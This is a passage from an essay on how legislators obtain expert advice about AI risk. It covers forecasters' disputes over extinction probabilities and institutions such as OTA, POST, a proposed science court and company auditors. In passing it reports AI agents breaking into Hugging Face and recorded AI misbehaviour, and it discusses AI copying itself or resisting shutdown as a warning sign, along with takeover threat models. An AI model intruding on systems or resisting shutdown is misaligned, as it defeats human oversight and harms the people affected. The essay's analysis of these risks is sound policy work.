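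Sceptics and worried participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI had received since the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, which is better evidence than Field's survey that ignorance isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

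The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Moderate differences at each step multiply into a much larger difference overall, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Step | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds human abilities by 2100 | 90% | 50% |
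| It develops goals that could lead to extinction | 60% | 10% |
| It is able to kill everyone | 70% | 10% |
| Society fails to stop it | 60% | 20% |
| All four | about 23% | 0.1% |

The participants based such figures partly on general beliefs about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and expected people to fare similarly beside a more intelligent AI. The worried group also put more trust than the sceptics in arguments with several theoretical steps.

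Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern by comparing optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction on the podcast. They traced about 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements to claims about cause and effect, 26 per cent to forecasts, 19 per cent to present facts and 11 per cent to values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both considered extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, much as they made jet engines safe over decades, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine.

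The two groups in the collaboration also disagreed largely about timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a broader set of disasters, including a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

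### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their views. The sceptics would respond most to the development of lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and the lack of one by 2030 would reassure the worried group.

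The evidence since then is mixed. The Hugging Face break-in and the 44 cases of misbehaviour that METR has recorded come close to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted, though an AI that copied itself or resisted shutdown would be stronger evidence. Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices did no better with AI, should reassure the sceptics somewhat about lethal technologies. The worried group has had less reassurance, since according to Hobbhahn people can no longer interpret some AI reasoning, which makes alignment harder to check.

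Superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have moved closer to the experts' view of how important AI will be. This shift is consistent with sceptics responding to events, but it concerns AI's importance rather than the risk of extinction.

Even a well-chosen event can be expected to close little of the gap. The best shared question would narrow it by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The reason is partly arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. It follows that

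P(catastrophe | finding) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(finding).

If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and the chance of some finding at 10 per cent, that finding can't raise their risk estimate above 1.2 per cent without contradicting their earlier estimates. Only an event that sceptics had thought very unlikely can raise their estimates much.

### Should the probabilities inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is past frequency. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for human extinction by AI. The second is theory. Astronomers can combine a physical theory with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the rate of large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is the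 forecaster's judgement, and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a guess expressed as a number isn't an adequate reason.

Some researchers argue that a good track record can't show whose guess is right. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. Telling the two apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score.

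This figure is misleading because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough to detect the difference, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. People can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare events, but a forecaster without that habit may still misunderstand AI.

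Defenders of forecasting reply that legislators who refuse to estimate a risk still act on an implied estimate. In the invented example used earlier, a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, disclosure duties cost 2 and cut its chance by a tenth, and strict limits cost 50 and halve its chance. On expected cost, disclosure beats doing nothing if the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent, and strict limits beat disclosure if it is above 12 per cent. A legislator who rejects both measures is therefore acting as if the chance were below 2 per cent.

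Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a legislator may vote no for other reasons, such as doubting that the measures would work or believing that the state must justify any restriction. Those reasons are fair, but they don't make the risk smaller, and a legislator who thinks they outweigh it has still made some judgement about its size. The defenders are therefore right that nobody who votes can avoid this judgement. However, legislators can't settle it here from the published figures, as the critics point out, because the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is below both thresholds and the worried group's 20 per cent is above both.

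The disagreement matters less as the feared harm grows. If the catastrophe did 200,000 units of harm, the threshold for strict limits would fall to 0.06 per cent, and both groups' estimates would be above it. Senators would then have to argue about whether extinction is that much worse than the cost of the limits, and whether the limits would halve the risk.

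## Can technical advice depend less on which witnesses a committee picks?

Saeri and colleagues' rule for choosing experts probably influenced how dangerous AI looked in their results. A committee chair has much more control, because the chair can choose five people by name. Legislatures have tried to depend less on the chair's choices by hiring permanent advisers and borrowing technologists, and governments have set up expert panels on AI. Reformers have also proposed a kind of court for scientific facts, and AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Someone, though not always the chair, still has to pick the experts under each of these arrangements.

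| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | What happens to disagreement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–95) | Its staff, under a board split evenly between the parties | Panels need not agree; reports offer options | Congress |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Its staff, under a board of MPs, peers and scientists | Short notes summarise competing views | Parliament, with some outside help |
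| Science court (proposed) | Neutral organisers pick judges; each side argues its own case | Judges publish findings and uncertainties | Government |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers; the chair and secretariat recruit writers | The text describes differing views | Mainly the UK government |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The AI Act sets no rule for minority views | Mainly the Commission |
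| Congressional fellowships | A nonprofit selects; offices accept | Advice stays private | Often private donors |
| Company auditors | The AI company | Depends on the contract | The AI company |

### Permanent advisers in Washington and London

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) partly because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Senators hearing from AI companies are also getting advice from people with a stake in the decision.

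Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the minority, and the board decided whether to approve it. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member.

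The staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties for each major study. The panel suggested approaches and criticised drafts, but OTA did not ask the panellists to agree and took responsibility for the conclusions itself. Outside experts reviewed the finished report, and the board had to authorise its release. Nearly 5,000 outsiders contributed each year. A chair could therefore choose a study's subject but not its contributors.

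OTA could also bring in a field that hearings had neglected. In its 1988 study of Reagan's missile defence, OTA examined the software at length and, like Parnas, warned of a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically when first used in a war.

OTA also made enemies through its work on missile defence. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, wrote a sceptical paper for it on space-based weapons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defence. An outside review is unlikely to reassure critics who distrust whoever chose the reviewers.

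When the House cut off OTA's money in 1995, supporters of the closure argued that other congressional agencies did similar work. Critics had long complained that OTA's reports came too late or leaned liberal. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, mainly blamed the closure on the rush to shrink government. Grassley, a Republican member of OTA's board, defended it as an unbiased source, so opinion did not divide entirely by party.

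Slowness would be a more serious problem for assessments of AI. A full assessment took one to two years, and new frontier models replace old ones within months. But some things committees need to know change more slowly, such as which laboratory skills are hard to learn or how liability law affects small firms. A parliamentary office can also work faster. Germany's parliament still has one, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the office published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

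Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office simply by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Duffany counts 51 co-sponsors for a bill to renew OTA in the Congress of 2019–20, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year than to the $22 million OTA cost when it closed.

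The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of the work. It began technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team grew from 49 people to a projected 175 and published 32 assessments in six years, including two on generative AI. It also writes two-page explainers in about three months and can advise a member in as little as a day. GAO concluded that it had substantially closed the gaps in scientific support that an outside review identified in 2019, but it was judging its own work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, called the team "better than nothing" but did not consider it a full replacement for OTA.

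GAO has no board of legislators from both parties to vouch for its choice of experts. Its budget is also vulnerable, because a publicly funded adviser can be independent of companies and donors but still depends on the majority that writes the budget. In 2025 a House bill would have cut GAO's funding by 49 per cent, and GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to curtail its scientific work. Congress eventually kept the funding about level.

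Even a bigger team can still finish a study too late for a hearing. In May 2026 GAO began studying how AI has changed what cyberattackers can do, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a register of work by parliamentary technology offices. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the study was still unfinished when the Senate held its hearing in September.

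The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a draft bill to give Congress its own nonpartisan science and technology adviser. The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a companion draft for an office that would recruit AI specialists and brief members, in classified form if necessary. Such an office could have helped senators assess the private briefings that Amodei offered them in 2023.

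The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has lasted longer than OTA. It opened in 1989 with money from donors. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. MPs and peers from several parties oversee its work on a board with outside scientists. POST's advisers interview researchers, companies, officials and campaigners for each note, which is usually about four pages long, and then ask specialists to review it. Doctoral students on placements, often funded by research councils or scientific societies, help write many of the notes.

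POST recommends no policy, which probably protects it from the accusations that damaged OTA. But the Lords could not have learned from a four-page summary of competing views whether Russell or Blunsom was right about existential risk. POST also doesn't choose a committee's witnesses.

### A court for facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted scientists to argue before judges. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to 1967, when Kantrowitz proposed a procedure to help non-scientists assess science more objectively. The idea attracted wide debate in the mid-1970s, and a task force he led for President Ford's administration proposed an experiment in 1976.

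In a science court, each side of a technical dispute would appoint a case manager and list the factual claims it thought important. Any claim the other side accepted would stand. The case managers would argue about the rest and cross-examine each other's experts before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. The panel would then publish what it thought the evidence showed and how uncertain it was. *The Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) defends a version of the plan in which the court would make no policy decisions or recommendations.

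Such a court could have assessed Amodei's biology warning by examining which steps of making a weapon the models of 2023 could help with. It would have had to leave out his word "substantial", because whether a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic is substantial depends partly on what people think a government should tolerate.

Critics objected that nobody can fully separate facts from values. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) replied in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that removing blatant value judgements is enough, because values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, do no harm.

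This answers that objection well, but it doesn't address Wynne's complaint that people disagree about which facts matter. The Operations Research Society's inquiry into Safeguard never examined whether the system would work, and a court with impeccable judges could fail in the same way if one side wrote its questions.

Minnesota came close to holding a science court in the late 1970s, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one on a high-voltage power line that farmers opposed. The two sides could not agree on the terms; the farmers wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed as well as its effects on health. Critics elsewhere feared that courtroom tactics would harden scientists' positions and that a verdict would make unsettled science look final. The federal government never ran a trial of the science court.

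Kantrowitz was still defending the separation of facts from values in 1995. He argued that people act on their hopes and so test them, while fears lead to restrictions that often prevent tests, so untested fears accumulate. Recombinant DNA is a partial counterexample, since fear of K12 gave scientists a reason to study it. A ban on training larger AI models would prevent some tests of fears about AI, but a duty to evaluate models before release would produce more of them.

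A science court would be least useful for assessing the chance of catastrophe, because many of the disputed facts lie in the future. Koçak and colleagues found that few of the disagreements they studied about extinction came down to values, so most are the kind a court is supposed to handle. But the judges might be able to report only that the evidence didn't support either side's confidence. That finding could still help a senator facing two confident witnesses.

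### International and European panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government chose Bengio to chair it and provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, while Bengio and the secretariat recruited the writers, who control the text. The latest edition, published in February 2026, reviews the evidence without recommending particular policies.

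The report describes disagreements among experts. For example, the 2025 edition recorded that some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it moderately likely but serious enough to deserve attention. This keeps readers from mistaking one view for a consensus. But the edition did not give the number of experts who held each view, so a legislator couldn't tell whether the sceptics were half the field or only a few people.

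Bengio signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, so a sceptic could reasonably worry about his influence. The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included his allies Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a wider range of views than most hearings offer, although an adviser can comment on a draft without agreeing with the final version.

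The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models and must declare their interests publicly. The panel advises national regulators and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. It can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

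The independence rule would exclude Amodei, Graham and anyone else who currently works on frontier models at a company. Former employees could qualify once they had cut ties with the company. The power to request information partly makes up for the lack of current insiders, because a professor with the right documents may learn more than an employee who works on one part of a model. The Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so the panel has almost no track record.

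The International AI Safety Report is mainly for governments and the EU panel is for regulators, so neither body works mainly for a legislature. A congressional committee can read what they publish, but it can't commission a study from them as a chair could from OTA. It also can't count on them for an answer when something new happens. The 2026 edition of the safety report, for example, came out five months before the Hugging Face break-in and so couldn't cover it.

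### Technologists on loan

Congressional offices can also take on fellows, specialists who usually work there for a year or two while an outside organisation pays them. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed fellows with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums with Schumer. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

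Open Philanthropy, which has long worried about catastrophic AI risk, set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

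Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, citing Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from existing harms such as bias and misinformation.

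Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy denied that the foundation had played an active role in choosing or placing fellows. He also denied that money motivated it. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment in Anthropic into philanthropy. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions.

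The evidence on screening is mixed. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The Washington Examiner reports that some Horizon fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. It also counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

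Nobody seems to have measured whether offices with fellows write different bills. Fellows may have more influence on who testifies, since staff help find the witnesses. A fellow who knows the AI safety community well would naturally suggest people from it, just as a former Google engineer might suggest other engineers. The public can't check this because nobody transcribes the advice given inside an office.

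Without fellows, many offices would probably rely more on companies. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, similarly argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) so that lawmakers have a good source of information other than the industry.

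Donor funding has also become a political weakness. In September 2026 several Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a movement closely aligned with Open Philanthropy. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI. A senator who dislikes a fellow's accurate memo can now dismiss it because of who paid the fellow. The Tech FUTURES draft would make that harder by including a fellowship inside the proposed congressional office.

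### Auditors inside the companies

Better advisers would still need facts about what happens inside AI companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, following voluntary commitments that executives signed at the White House in September. In November, Amodei had gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws to require outside testing and put evaluators inside frontier companies.

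An auditor who can read a company's logs and rerun its tests could check much of what witnesses have told legislators. The auditor could verify, for example, the success rates OpenAI published for its research agents, so senators would not have to take the company's word for them.

But under the September commitments, the companies hire the auditors. American firms have long paid the accountants who check their books, and Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but AI auditors have no equivalent. Unless AI auditors must publish their findings or send them to a public body, a committee will mostly hear about those findings from the companies.

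Evaluators based permanently inside a company could see models before release and would not need new permission to investigate each incident, which METR needed at OpenAI. But they may come to share the assumptions of the staff they work beside every day, and they would need the right to report outside the company without its approval.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which LegisLetter's *AI regulation* lists as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make the federal government responsible for testing AI. The government would have to recruit testers who could earn far more at AI companies, and an administration that considered AI danger a "hoax" might test half-heartedly.

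A committee could check federal test results more easily than private audits. If the Department of Energy held the results, the committee could ask GAO's technology team to review them, because GAO has a legal right to examine federal agencies' records. A private auditor's files would normally be out of GAO's reach, so the committee would need a subpoena, which depends on the chair or the majority, as the witness list does.
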